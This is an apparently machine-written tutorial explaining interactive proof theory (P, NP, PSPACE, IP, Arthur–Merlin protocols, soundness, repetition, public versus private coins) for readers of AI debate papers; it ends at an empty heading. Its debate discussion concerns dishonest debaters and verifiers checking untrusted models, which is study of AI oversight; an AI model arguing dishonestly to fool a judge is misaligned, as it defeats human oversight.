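# Interactive proof theory for readers of AI debate papers

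## What does a reader need to know before the first theorem in a debate paper?

Interactive proof theory is the branch of computational complexity theory that studies how a weak checker can get correct answers from a powerful party it does not trust. It dates from the mid-1980s. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have used its definitions to analyse a training method called debate, in which two AI models argue for competing answers and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not weigh all the merits of both places, and training rewards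 the debater who wins it.

Nobody can prove a theorem about a person's judgement, so Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm that returns one bit. When both debaters play perfectly, the questions such a judge can settle correctly form the complexity class PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Later papers use the same vocabulary but make different assumptions.

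### Languages and polynomial time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that can be asked about infinitely many inputs, such as "is this number prime?". Theorists write each input as a string of bits and call the set of inputs whose answer is yes a language. The language of the primes contains 10, 11, 101 and 111, the binary forms of 2, 3, 5 and 7. In a debate paper, "x ∈ L" or "x in L" means only that the right answer for x is yes. A single input cannot be hard in this theory, because some program has its answer built in, so theorists measure how the computation needed to solve the whole problem grows as inputs get longer.

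The restriction to yes-or-no questions is less limiting than it may seem, because anyone who can always tell whether a given string is the start of some solution can build a whole solution one bit at a time.

An algorithm's running time on inputs of length n is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that length. It runs in polynomial time if some fixed polynomial, say 5n^3, bounds that number for every n. At n = 100, n^3 is a million, while the exponential 2^n has 31 digits. Length is measured in bits, and a 100-bit number is around 2^100, so a program that tries possible divisors one by one takes exponential time. Haines (2023), in *Interactive Proof Systems*, gives two reasons for treating polynomial time as the standard for feasible computation. Combining polynomial-time algorithms gives another polynomial-time algorithm, and in past experience natural problems with a polynomial-time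 algorithm have also had a reasonably fast one.

Papers write "Turing machine M" where a programmer would write "program", and M(x) = 1 means that M answers yes on x.

### Five classes

**P** is the class of languages that some polynomial-time algorithm decides correctly on every input. Primality is in P, though proving this took a much more sophisticated algorithm than trial division.

**BPP** allows the algorithm to toss coins and sometimes err. Under the usual rule, stated in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the machine accepts with probability above 2/3 if x is in L and below 1/3 if it is not. These thresholds are conventional, since repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as one likes. A typical problem is whether two algebraic expressions in many variables, such as (x+y)(x−y) and x² − y², denote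 the same polynomial. Multiplying them out can take exponential time, so the randomized algorithm plugs in random values modulo a large prime p and compares the results. Equal polynomials always agree, while different polynomials of degree d agree at a random point with probability at most d/p, which is under 1% for degree 20 and a prime above 2,000. No polynomial-time algorithm without coin tosses is known for this problem. The proof that IP = PSPACE relies heavily on the same fact about polynomials, as Mennicke's lecture slides *Interactive Proof Systems* (2026) show in detail.

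**NP** contains the languages whose yes answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of 0s and 1s makes a formula true. For the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ z, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", the choice x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 proves that the answer is yes. If the answer is no, no string may pass the check. Nobody knows a comparably short kind of proof that works for every formula with no satisfying choice. Irving and colleagues liken P to supervised learning, where a person can show the right answer, and NP to reinforcement learning, where a person can only recognise a good result, such as a robot's backflip.

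**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go on an n-by-n board with a limit on the number of turns. Another is simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided its state stays small.

**NEXP** is like NP, except that the proofs of yes answers may be exponentially long and the checker may take exponential time to read them. One NEXP problem is to decide, given a checking program M, an input x and a number T in binary, whether any proof makes M accept x within T steps. Twenty binary digits are enough to write a T of a million, so the proof can be exponentially longer than the input. Umans's slides, in *NTIME Hierarchy Theorem*, use questions of the form "does this machine accept x in so many steps?" to separate NP from NEXP.

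### Complete problems, and a game in three moves

A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Reducing problem A to problem B means translating each input of A, in polynomial time, into an input of B with the same answer. A protocol that lets a weak verifier check one PSPACE-complete problem works for every problem in PSPACE, because the verifier can translate the input first.

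TQBF is the usual choice. Its inputs are formulas in which every variable carries a quantifier, ∃ ("there exists") or ∀ ("for all"), and the question is whether the formula is true. In the notes by Bun (2023), in *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, the example is

∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ z.

The formula can be played as a game between two players. The Existential player sets x and z and tries to make the part after the quantifiers true, while the Universal player sets y and tries to make it false. They move in the order of the quantifiers. If the Existential player sets x = 0, the Universal player sets y = 0, which makes x ∨ y false, and wins whatever z is. If the Existential player sets x = 1 instead, x ∨ y is true whatever y is, and the Existential player wins by setting z = 1. The Existential player therefore has a winning strategy, which is what it means for the formula to be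 true. If the last quantifier were ∀z, the Universal player would set z = 0 and win, so the new formula is false.

SAT is the one-player version, with ∃ in front of every variable. Formulas whose quantifiers alternate a fixed number of times give the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which debate papers often mention. Its second level, Σ2, consists of questions of the form "there is an x such that for all y". If the number of alternations can grow with the input, the formulas give PSPACE.

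TQBF is in PSPACE because an algorithm can try both values of the first variable, solve the shorter formula each time, and reuse the memory. With 100 variables this takes 2^100 evaluations, but the algorithm only has to remember its place on each of 100 levels. Completeness also requires that every problem in PSPACE reduce to TQBF. A computation with polynomial memory can pass through exponentially many configurations, and "M accepts x" means that a path leads from the starting configuration to the accepting one. Bun turns this claim into a game. Player 1 names a configuration halfway along the supposed path, Player 2 picks the half to challenge, and they repeat until only one step remains, which is easy to check. A path of 2^m steps takes m rounds. Writing a separate copy of the claim for each half would double the formula at every level, so Bun uses a single copy with a ∀ that ranges over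 both halves. Debate protocols use the same halving, with Alice as Player 1 and Bob as Player 2.

### Which gaps are real

The classes nest. With EXP for the problems solvable in exponential time,

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A PSPACE machine can try every NP proof in turn, which gives the second inclusion. It must also halt within exponential time, since it has only exponentially many configurations and would loop if it repeated one, which gives the third. BPP contains P and sits inside the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a theorem on the syllabus of Hirsch (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, and hence inside PSPACE.

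Containment leaves open whether the larger class is really larger.

| Pair | Status |
|---|---|
| P and EXP | proved different |
| NP and NEXP | proved different |
| P and NP | open; most researchers expect a difference |
| P and PSPACE | open; most researchers expect a difference |
| PSPACE and NEXP | open |
| P and BPP | open; many researchers expect them to be equal |
| BPP and NEXP | open, surprisingly |

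Both proved separations come from hierarchy theorems, which show that machines given sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. *Hierarchy Theorems, Padding, Ladner's Theorem* (Bun, 2023) proves this for ordinary machines by building a machine D that takes the description of a machine, runs that machine on its own description up to a generous time limit, and returns the opposite answer. Any machine that always finishes well within the limit disagrees with D on at least one input, so no such machine decides D's language. Since 4^n steps are more than enough to simulate 2^n steps, and 2^n outgrows every polynomial, P differs from EXP. Separating NP from NEXP is harder because a machine that accepts when some proof works cannot simply reverse its answer, which would require accepting when no proof works. *Computational Complexity Theory* (2025), by Chen, who has also co-authored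 recent debate papers, proves this version by delaying the reversal to a much longer input, on which there is time to try every proof.

For debate, the open rows matter more than the settled ones. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could answer every PSPACE question alone, so the theorem about debate would still be true but would show no advantage from debate. Hardly anyone believes the two classes are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ, so debate's advantage over an unaided judge remains a conjecture. Protocols that reach NEXP have a proven advantage if the judge is deterministic, because P differs from EXP and EXP is contained in NEXP. If the judge can toss coins, even this advantage is unproven.

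### Oracles

An oracle is a black box that answers queries in one step. Formally, it is a function O that takes a string of bits of some fixed length and returns one bit. M^O is a machine M that can write down a query z and receive O(z) at the next step, however long O(z) would otherwise take to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let M be a set of natural-language instructions and O be human judgement together with any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. Their oracle may also be random, so the same query can get different answers.

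The superscript can also be attached to a class. NP^O contains the problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time machine can check with the help of O. One such problem is whether O returns yes on any n-bit query. The proof is the query itself, which the machine checks by querying O once. Without the proof, a machine may have to try all 2^n queries, because it cannot see how O produces its answers.

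An oracle call counts as one step, so running time doesn't reflect the effort of asking a person, and debate papers count queries separately. In the set-up of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters and the verifier all consult O, but a debater's query stands for the model's own prediction of what a human would say, and only the verifier's queries go to human raters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead counts the bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect. A theorem may also fail when an oracle is added, and IP = PSPACE does not hold relative to every oracle.

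### Why #P is not a class of languages

#P (read "sharp P") is the class of functions that count the proofs an NP checker would accept. Its best-known member is #SAT, the number of satisfying choices of a formula; for (x ∨ y) ∧ z that number is 3. A count is not a yes or a no, so #P contains no languages and cannot be a subset of PSPACE. Mennicke gets a decision problem out of #SAT by taking pairs of a formula and a number k and asking whether k is the right count.

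Irving and colleagues nonetheless write that #P is strictly contained in PSPACE. The usual correction is that P^#P, the class of problems a polynomial-time machine can solve with an oracle for counting, is contained in PSPACE. "Strictly" should also be dropped, because nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Their example still holds, because counting the primes of up to n bits takes exponentially many primality tests but requires storing only a small running total, so the question "are there exactly k of them?" is in PSPACE.

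### Worst case and average case

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, while an average-case guarantee holds for most inputs drawn from some distribution. Every class above is defined by a worst-case guarantee. In the definition of BPP, the machine must be correct with probability at least 2/3 on each x separately, and the only randomness is in the machine's coins. In machine learning, an accuracy of 2/3 usually means instead that the model is right on two thirds of a test set.

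Irving and colleagues report both a theorem and an experiment in one paper. In the experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These accuracies are averages over images. Repeating a protocol reduces error that comes from the verifier's coin flips, but it may not reduce the classifier's error, because the classifier may fail on the same images every time.

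Later experiments with human and language-model judges also report accuracy. The usual baseline is "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes the finding that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. That proportion is part of the distribution over which accuracy is measured, and the comparison could be quite different if the consultant argued for the truth nineteen times in twenty.

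Some theory papers prove worst-case guarantees, which hold for every question, while others prove only average-case ones. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) draw the questions from a distribution and prove that an honest debater defeats a dishonest one on average. A guarantee of 99% over that distribution allows the protocol to fail every time on a particular 1% of questions, which matters if someone hostile chooses the questions or if the mix of questions changes after training. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems, but grant that the average-case version is enough to make trained debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions.

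Hardness is also a worst-case notion. TQBF is PSPACE-complete, but many of the formulas that come up in practice may be easy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that no AI is likely to solve the worst instances of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. They think a system that seems to do so, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, has probably learned something about the inputs that occur in nature. Their objection doesn't affect the mathematics of the debate theorem, but it challenges the assumption that debaters play perfectly on every input. Training can at best produce debaters who play well on inputs like those they have seen.

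## What is an interactive proof, and what do completeness and soundness promise?

An NP proof is a fixed string that the prover writes down and the verifier checks without further communication. In 1985, two papers at the same conference introduced proof systems in which the verifier can also toss coins and ask questions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, likened an NP proof to one "written down in a book" and their interactive proofs to ones "explained in class", where the audience can stop the lecturer at a doubtful step. Babai (1985), in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, independently proposed a system in which King Arthur, the verifier, questions the wizard Merlin, the prover. According to Babai and Moran (1988), Babai wanted a class just above NP that would include certain problems about groups of matrices, while Goldwasser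 and colleagues hoped to capture every claim that a weak verifier can check efficiently. Merlin sees all of Arthur's coin tosses, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier keep its tosses secret.

### The definition

A verifier V is a polynomial-time program that takes the input x, a string r of random bits, and the messages exchanged so far. It returns either its next message or a verdict, "accept" or "reject". A prover P is any function that takes x and the messages so far and returns the next message, however hard that function is to compute. The prover does not receive r. The whole conversation has polynomial length.

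Fix two numbers c and s, with c larger than s. V is the verifier of an interactive proof for the language L if the following holds for every x:

- **Completeness.** If x ∈ L, there is a prover P such that Pr_r[V accepts x after talking to P] ≥ c.
- **Soundness.** If x ∉ L, then for every prover P*, Pr_r[V accepts x after talking to P*] ≤ s.

IP is the class of languages that have such a verifier with c = 2/3 and s = 1/3. The subscript r means that only the verifier's coins are random. Letting the prover toss coins too would not improve its best chance of success, because that chance would be an average over the prover's tosses, and some fixed outcome does at least as well as the average.

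The order of the quantifiers matters. The verifier's program comes first and is the same for all inputs. The input x comes next, followed by a prover, who may know both x and the verifier's program, and then the verifier's coins r. A cheating prover can therefore prepare for any question the verifier might ask but cannot know which one it will ask. If the coins came before the prover, soundness would require that for most r no prover can succeed. This is a much stronger condition, and the graph protocol below does not meet it.

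Completeness only requires that some good prover, called the honest prover, exists. Mennicke notes that if there is a good prover for each x, then there is a single good prover for all of them, since a prover may be any function of x. A prover who sends nonsense can still make the verifier reject a true claim, so a rejection is evidence against the claim only if the prover was trying to convince the verifier. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, for the same reason, an interactive proof for L does not automatically yield one for the opposite question.

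The definition is meaningful only if c is greater than s. With c = s = 1/2, a verifier that ignores x and flips a coin would satisfy both conditions for every language. Goldwasser and colleagues originally required both error probabilities to fall below any given inverse power of the input length n, such as 1/n or 1/n², once n is large enough. Babai and Moran required only c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, but repeating the protocol reduces the errors enough to meet the stronger requirement.

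According to Goldwasser and colleagues, soundness holds even if the verifier does not know or trust the machine it is interacting with, provided the verifier can trust its own coin tosses.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of numbered points with lines between some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. That renumbering is a short proof that they are isomorphic. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, and trying all renumberings quickly becomes impractical, since 20 points already allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Goldreich and colleagues found an interactive proof for non-isomorphism.

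Let G1 be the path with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let G2 be the star with lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. Both graphs have four points and three lines. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, which is true because point 1 in the star has three lines and no point in the path does. The protocol runs as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose i = 1 or i = 2. Say the result is i = 1.
2. The verifier picks a random renumbering of the four points, say 1→3, 2→1, 3→4, 4→2, and applies it to G1. The lines become 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. It sends this new graph H to the prover and keeps i and the renumbering secret.
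3. The prover works out which of the two graphs H is isomorphic to. No point of H has three lines, so H came from the path, and the prover answers 1.
4. The verifier accepts if the answer equals i.

An honest prover always gets this right, so c = 1, which theorists call perfect completeness. The verifier could find the answer alone for graphs with four points, but in general it can't for large graphs. It can still do its part on large graphs, because shuffling a graph and comparing two numbers are easy.

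The claim becomes false if we replace the star with a graph G2 whose lines are 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, because this graph is also a path, running 3, 1, 4, 2. There are twelve different paths on four numbered points, and for each one, exactly two of the 24 possible renumberings turn G1 into it and exactly two turn the new G2 into it. H is therefore equally likely to have come from either graph, whichever path it is, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't learn anything about i from it. Any answer of 1 or 2 is right with probability 1/2, which is the soundness error of a single run.

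In a draft of *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) explain interactive proofs with a taste test. Marla says she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Arthur, who may taste no difference himself, tests her fifty times by shuffling the cups out of her sight and asking her which is which.

The test depends on Arthur hiding the shuffle. A prover who saw i could repeat it back and win every time, even when the graphs are isomorphic, so the soundness error would rise from 1/2 to 1. Arthur must also keep the renumbering secret. A prover who knew it could undo it on H, which in the example gives the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. These match G1 exactly as the input lists it and differ from the new G2. Testing the protocol only on true claims would not reveal such a leak, because completeness is unaffected. Non-isomorphism also has an interactive proof in which the prover sees all the coins, but it needs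 a different idea.

Secrecy also prevents the verifier from using the transcript of a successful run to convince anyone else, because the verifier could have chosen i, built H and written down the right answer without any prover. Babai and Moran note more generally that third parties have difficulty accepting the outcome because the verifier must toss the coins itself.

### Repeating the protocol

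If the verifier runs the graph protocol ten times with fresh coins and accepts only if every answer is right, the honest prover still always succeeds, but a cheater has to guess all ten coin tosses and succeeds with probability 1/1024.

The same rule would be a disaster for a protocol with c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, because even the honest prover gets through ten runs in a row less than 2% of the time. The remedy is a majority vote. Suppose the claim is false and the verifier makes k independent runs. It accepts in at most a third of them on average, and the vote goes wrong only if it accepts in at least half. The share of accepting runs must then exceed its average by δ = 1/6 or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random variables, limits the probability of this to

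exp(−2δ²k) = exp(−k/18).

The same calculation, with acceptance and rejection swapped, gives the same bound for a true claim. To get the bound below 1%, k must be at least 18 × ln 100, or 82.9, so 83 runs are enough. The bound overestimates the error, which an exact calculation puts at 0.8% after 49 runs. Since the bound falls exponentially with k, getting it below one in a million takes 249 runs, only three times as many as one in a hundred.

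The threshold for accepting has to lie between s and c, so a majority vote, which sets it at one half, does not always work. In the graph protocol, a cheating prover passes each run with probability 1/2, so he also wins a majority vote over any odd number of runs with probability 1/2. With a threshold midway between s and c, Hoeffding's inequality bounds both kinds of error after k runs by exp(−k(c−s)²/2). The table gives the number of runs for which the relevant bound drops below 1%.

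| c | s | Accept if | Runs for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | all runs accept | 7 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | more than half accept | 83 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | more than three quarters accept | 103 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | more than half accept | 23,026 |

The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the gap shrinks like 1/n, the verifier needs about n² times as many runs as it would for a constant gap, which is still feasible in polynomial time. A gap of 2^(−n) would take exponentially many runs, more than a polynomial-time verifier can carry out.

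### One run after another, or all at once

The calculation above assumed independent runs, but a cheating prover does not have to treat them independently. The bounds still hold if the runs happen one after another. The prover knows what happened in earlier runs, but the verifier flips new coins each time, so the chance of passing the next run is still at most s whatever happened before.

Sequential runs multiply the number of rounds, so theorists often prefer to run the copies in parallel. In each round, the verifier sends its messages for all k copies together, and the prover answers them together. The prover's answer in copy 1 may then depend on the verifier's message in copy 2, so it is no longer obvious that the error probabilities multiply.

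When copies of a proof run in parallel, their highest acceptance probabilities multiply exactly if the verifier accepts only when every copy accepts. Goldreich (2025) proves this in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems* with a tree of all possible conversations about a fixed x. Each finished conversation has the value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects, and the other values are calculated from these back to the root. Where the verifier speaks, the value is the average over its possible messages, weighted by their probabilities. Where the prover speaks, it is the largest value among the possible replies, since the best cheater chooses that one. The value at the root is the highest acceptance probability that any prover can achieve.

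A position in k parallel games is a list of k positions in the single game, and its value is the product of their values. This holds at the end of the game because the verifier accepts only if all k copies end in 1. It holds on a prover's turn because the prover picks one reply in each copy, and since values are never negative, the product is largest when each reply has the highest value in its own copy. It holds on a verifier's turn because the coins of different copies are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. So if a prover can get a false claim accepted with probability at most s in a single run, it can do so in k parallel runs with probability at most s^k, even if it coordinates its replies across copies.

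Majority voting is harder to analyze. Goldreich conjectures that the best cheater still plays each copy separately, but uses an argument that doesn't depend on this. For any chosen set of j copies, the tree argument shows that the prover gets all of them accepted with probability at most s^j. A 1997 theorem by Panconesi and Srinivasan shows that this is enough to give the same bound on the majority as independent runs would, even if the copies are not independent. Eighty-three parallel copies therefore also bring the error below 1%. Fu Yuxi's lecture slides, *Interactive Proof System*, reach the same conclusion in one line by noting that an optimal prover exists. However, the existence of an optimal prover for one copy does not show how it would play against a vote over many.

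All of this assumes a single prover with unlimited computing power. Parallel repetition behaves differently with several provers. Haitner cites earlier work in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* showing that it can also fail to reduce the soundness error at all when the prover's computing power is bounded.

### Questions without coins

Interaction adds nothing to NP if the verifier tosses no coins. Such a verifier accepts with probability 0 or 1, so completeness and soundness require it to accept every true claim when the prover gives the right answers and never to accept a false one. Its questions depend only on the input and the earlier answers, so a prover who knows its program can predict them all. For example, if the verifier checks the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ z by asking for the values of x, y and z one at a time, the prover can send all three at the start.

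Arora and Barak prove that every language L with a coin-free interactive proof is in NP. They use a transcript of the whole conversation as the certificate. A polynomial-time checker reruns the verifier's program and confirms that it would have sent each of the verifier's messages and accepted at the end. If x is in L, a transcript that passes this check exists. If x is not in L, none exists, because a prover could send the prover's messages from it and make the verifier accept, which soundness forbids. The converse holds because an NP proof is already a conversation with a single message.

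Coins also add nothing if the soundness error must be exactly zero. No sequence of coin tosses then leads the verifier to accept a false claim, so the transcript and coin tosses together can serve as a certificate, and the language is again in NP. Goldreich and colleagues point out that removing the soundness error entirely from their own protocol would therefore show that graph non-isomorphism is in NP. By contrast, every language in IP has a protocol with perfect completeness (c = 1), though this is not easy to prove.

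Conversation and coins together, whether the coins are secret or public, give the whole of PSPACE.

### Which number does "soundness" name?

The condition on false claims has two equivalent forms. Goldwasser and colleagues require the probability that the verifier accepts to be small, while Goldreich and colleagues require the probability that it rejects to be large. Authors use the word "soundness" for either number. Fu Yuxi calls the 1/3 in the definition of IP the "soundness parameter". Arora and Barak's draft states the condition with 1/3, but a remark on the same page discusses replacing "the constant 2/3" in that condition with 1, which makes sense only if the constant is the probability of rejection.

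The phrase "soundness error" avoids the problem, because it can only mean the probability that a false claim is accepted. Goldreich also uses "completeness error" for 1 − c, and calls the larger of the two the error probability of the system. In the graph protocol, the soundness error is 1/2 and the completeness error is 0, so the error probability is 1/2.

When a paper says only "soundness", the formal statement usually shows whether it means the soundness error or the soundness guarantee. The number is the error if the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most that number, and the guarantee if the verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least that number. The completeness figure can also help. "Completeness 2/3 and soundness 2/3" must refer to the guarantee, since an error of 2/3 would leave no gap between the acceptance probabilities for true and false claims.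 If the number falls towards zero as the protocol is repeated, it is the error. "Soundness 1/2" means the same thing under both conventions.

Sometimes you can't tell from the numbers alone which meaning of soundness is intended. "Completeness 0.95 and soundness 0.9" could describe a protocol that accepts false claims 90% of the time, with a gap of only 0.05, or one that accepts them 10% of the time, with a gap of 0.85. By the formula above, reaching 1% error takes 3,685 runs under the first reading and 13 under the second.

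## What changes when the prover sees the verifier's coins?

The graph protocol fails if the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. In an Arthur–Merlin protocol Merlin sees all of them, because Arthur's only messages are the outcomes of his tosses. *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) argues that Arthur loses nothing by sending the raw bits, since Merlin can do any computation on them that Arthur would have done. Merlin knows every past toss but, as Arora and Barak put it, cannot predict a future one, so it matters who speaks first. The names of the classes give the order in which they speak.

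### Merlin first, or Arthur first

In MA, Merlin sends a proof π, and then Arthur tosses coins r. In AM, Arthur sends r first, and Merlin chooses π after seeing it. In both, a deterministic polynomial-time program V takes x, π and r and accepts or rejects.

| | If x ∈ L | If x ∉ L |
|---|---|---|
| MA | some π has Pr_r[V(x, π, r) = 1] ≥ 2/3 | every π has Pr_r[V(x, π, r) = 1] ≤ 1/3 |
| AM | Pr_r[some π has V(x, π, r) = 1] ≥ 2/3 | Pr_r[some π has V(x, π, r) = 1] ≤ 1/3 |

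An MA proof can be written in a book like an NP proof, and each reader checks it with fresh coins. An AM proof is Merlin's reply to one particular string r of Arthur's coin tosses, so a later reader has no reason to believe that r was random. Babai and Moran suggest that people could agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and record Merlin's reply to it. This doesn't work if Arthur has to toss again after Merlin's reply and Merlin has to answer again.

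Seeing the coins first can greatly help a cheating prover. Suppose a claim is false, Merlin has only three possible proofs, and each passes for a different third of the coin strings. If he must choose a proof before seeing the coin string r, he succeeds with probability 1/3, which MA allows. If he sees r first, he picks the proof that passes for that r and always succeeds.

Every problem in MA is nevertheless in AM, because Arthur can first make the error much smaller. Suppose proofs are 100 bits long. Arthur checks the same proof about 2,500 times with fresh coins and takes the majority verdict. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given false proof then passes with probability at most 2^(−200). There are 2^100 possible proofs, so the probability that any of them passes for random coins r is at most 2^100 × 2^(−200) = 2^(−100). Arthur can therefore safely send all his coins in advance.

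MA contains NP, since Arthur can check an NP proof without coins, and BPP, since he can ignore Merlin and decide alone. AM lies inside Π2, the class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy whose questions begin "for all y there is an x". MA lies inside both Σ2 and Π2.

NP ∪ BPP ⊆ MA ⊆ AM ⊆ Π2

To see why AM lies in Π2, suppose Arthur has reduced the error so far that Merlin can answer almost every r if the claim is true and almost none if it is false. Take a list of polynomially many strings s1, …, st, and for each si, make an altered copy of r by flipping the bits where si has a 1. If the claim is true, then for every list there is an r for which Merlin can answer all t altered copies, because each alteration rules out only a tiny fraction of the r's. If the claim is false, there is a list for which every r has at least one altered copy that Merlin can't answer. So the claim is true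 exactly when, for every list, there exist an r and t answers that all pass, which is a Π2 condition.

Nobody has proved that any of these inclusions is strict, and a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE. Many researchers expect MA and AM to equal NP, which would follow from plausible lower bounds on circuit size.

### Counting a set that Arthur can't list

With public coins, graph non-isomorphism needs a different protocol. In *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986), Merlin, the prover, proves that a certain set is large.

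The set S is built from all graphs that are isomorphic to G1 or to G2. In the four-point example, 12 graphs are paths and 4 are stars, so there are 16 such graphs if G1 is a path and G2 a star, and 12 if both are paths. Counting each graph once for every renumbering that leaves it unchanged turns this difference into an exact factor of two. A path has two of these renumberings (do nothing, or reverse it) and a star has six (any reordering of its three outer points). The 12 paths contribute 24 pairs of a graph and a renumbering, and so do the 4 stars. In general, a graph on n points and its isomorphic copies together contribute n! pairs, however symmetric the graph is. The set S of all such pairs therefore has 2·n! elements if G1 and G2 are not isomorphic and n! if they are.

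Arthur cannot list S when n is large, but he can check that a given pair belongs to it once Merlin shows him a renumbering that turns G1 or G2 into the graph in the pair. The set lower-bound protocol uses this check as follows, with 128 targets for the four-point case.

1. Arthur picks a random hash function h, which sends every possible pair to one of the 128 targets, and a random target y. He sends both to Merlin.
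2. Merlin looks for an element z of S with h(z) = y. He sends z and the renumbering that proves z is in S.
3. Arthur accepts if the renumbering is correct and h(z) = y.

A completely random h would take too long to write down, so Arthur sets h(z) to the last seven bits of az + b. Here z is a bit string read as an element of a finite field, a finite number system with division, and a and b are random elements of the same field. For two different inputs z and z′, exactly one choice of a and b gives any particular pair of values for az + b and az′ + b. The hash values of any two different inputs are therefore independent and uniform, which is all the analysis needs.

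If both graphs are paths, S has 24 elements, which hit at most 24 of the 128 targets, so Merlin can answer with probability at most 24/128 = 0.1875. If one is a star, S has 48 elements, each of which hits y with probability 1/128. These probabilities add up to 48/128 = 0.375, but the sum counts some cases more than once, since two elements may both hit y. There are 1,128 pairs of elements, and both elements of any given pair hit y with probability 1/128². Subtracting 1,128/16,384, or about 0.069, leaves a success probability of at least 0.306.

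So a true claim passes at least 30.6% of the time and a false one at most 18.75% of the time. By the formula from the previous section, 655 copies with a threshold midway between these rates bring each error below 1%. Arthur can run the copies in parallel. Merlin speaks last, so each copy's coins alone determine whether it has a winning answer, and he gains nothing by coordinating his answers across copies.

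For larger graphs Arthur uses more targets, between two and four times 2·n!. For graphs with 20 points, the targets are 64 bits long. The gap between the two probabilities stays above a constant, so the number of copies does not have to grow.

Babai and Moran credit an earlier paper by Sipser with the idea of estimating sizes by hashing. Their own public-coin protocol for connected graphs counts symmetries instead. If G1 and G2 have a and b symmetries, the two graphs together have a·b, or twice as many if they are isomorphic, because they can then be swapped. For example, a path with 2 symmetries and a star with 6 have 12 together, while two such paths have 8. Merlin proves rough lower bounds on a and b and a rough upper bound on the combined number.

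### Removing secrets from any protocol

Goldwasser and Sipser proved that a public-coin protocol with two extra messages can replace any private-coin protocol. In symbols, IP[k] ⊆ AM[k+2], where k is the number of messages. An online EPFL course describes the increase as one extra round, which is equivalent if a round is a question and its answer.

Wu's *Interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur games* sketches the case of one private question and one answer. Arthur reveals a random string r. Merlin works out which question q the private-coin verifier would have asked with these coins, and sends q with his answer. Because he could tailor the answer to r, he must show that the verifier would accept it for most of the coin strings that lead to q, not just for r. He uses the hashing protocol to prove that this set of accepting strings is large.

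In the graph protocol, a coin string consists of i and a renumbering. If both graphs are paths, any answer Merlin gives is right for only half of the strings that lead to H, even though he knows which string Arthur drew. If G1 is a path and G2 is a star, two strings lead to each path and six to each star, and Merlin can give an answer that is right for every string that leads to H. These uneven numbers complicate the general proof, because Arthur may not know how many strings lead to a question q, and so how many targets to use in the hashing test. Goldwasser and Sipser group questions with roughly the same number of strings and run the test within each group.

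The new protocol can require much more computation from the honest prover. In the secret version of the graph protocol, the prover has to tell which graph H came from, while in the public version the prover must search a huge set for an element with the right hash. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) proves that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), no general conversion that only runs the original prover and verifier as black boxes can guarantee an efficient honest prover, even when the original one runs in polynomial time. The paper also proves a rough converse, that if a certain kind of one-way function does not exist, essentially every such protocol can be converted efficiently. Particular protocols may still convert efficiently, for instance when it is easy to estimate how many coin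 strings are consistent with a partial conversation. For AI systems, the honest prover has to be a model that someone can train and run, so the equivalence of secret and public coins is less reassuring than it sounds.

### Why a third message adds nothing

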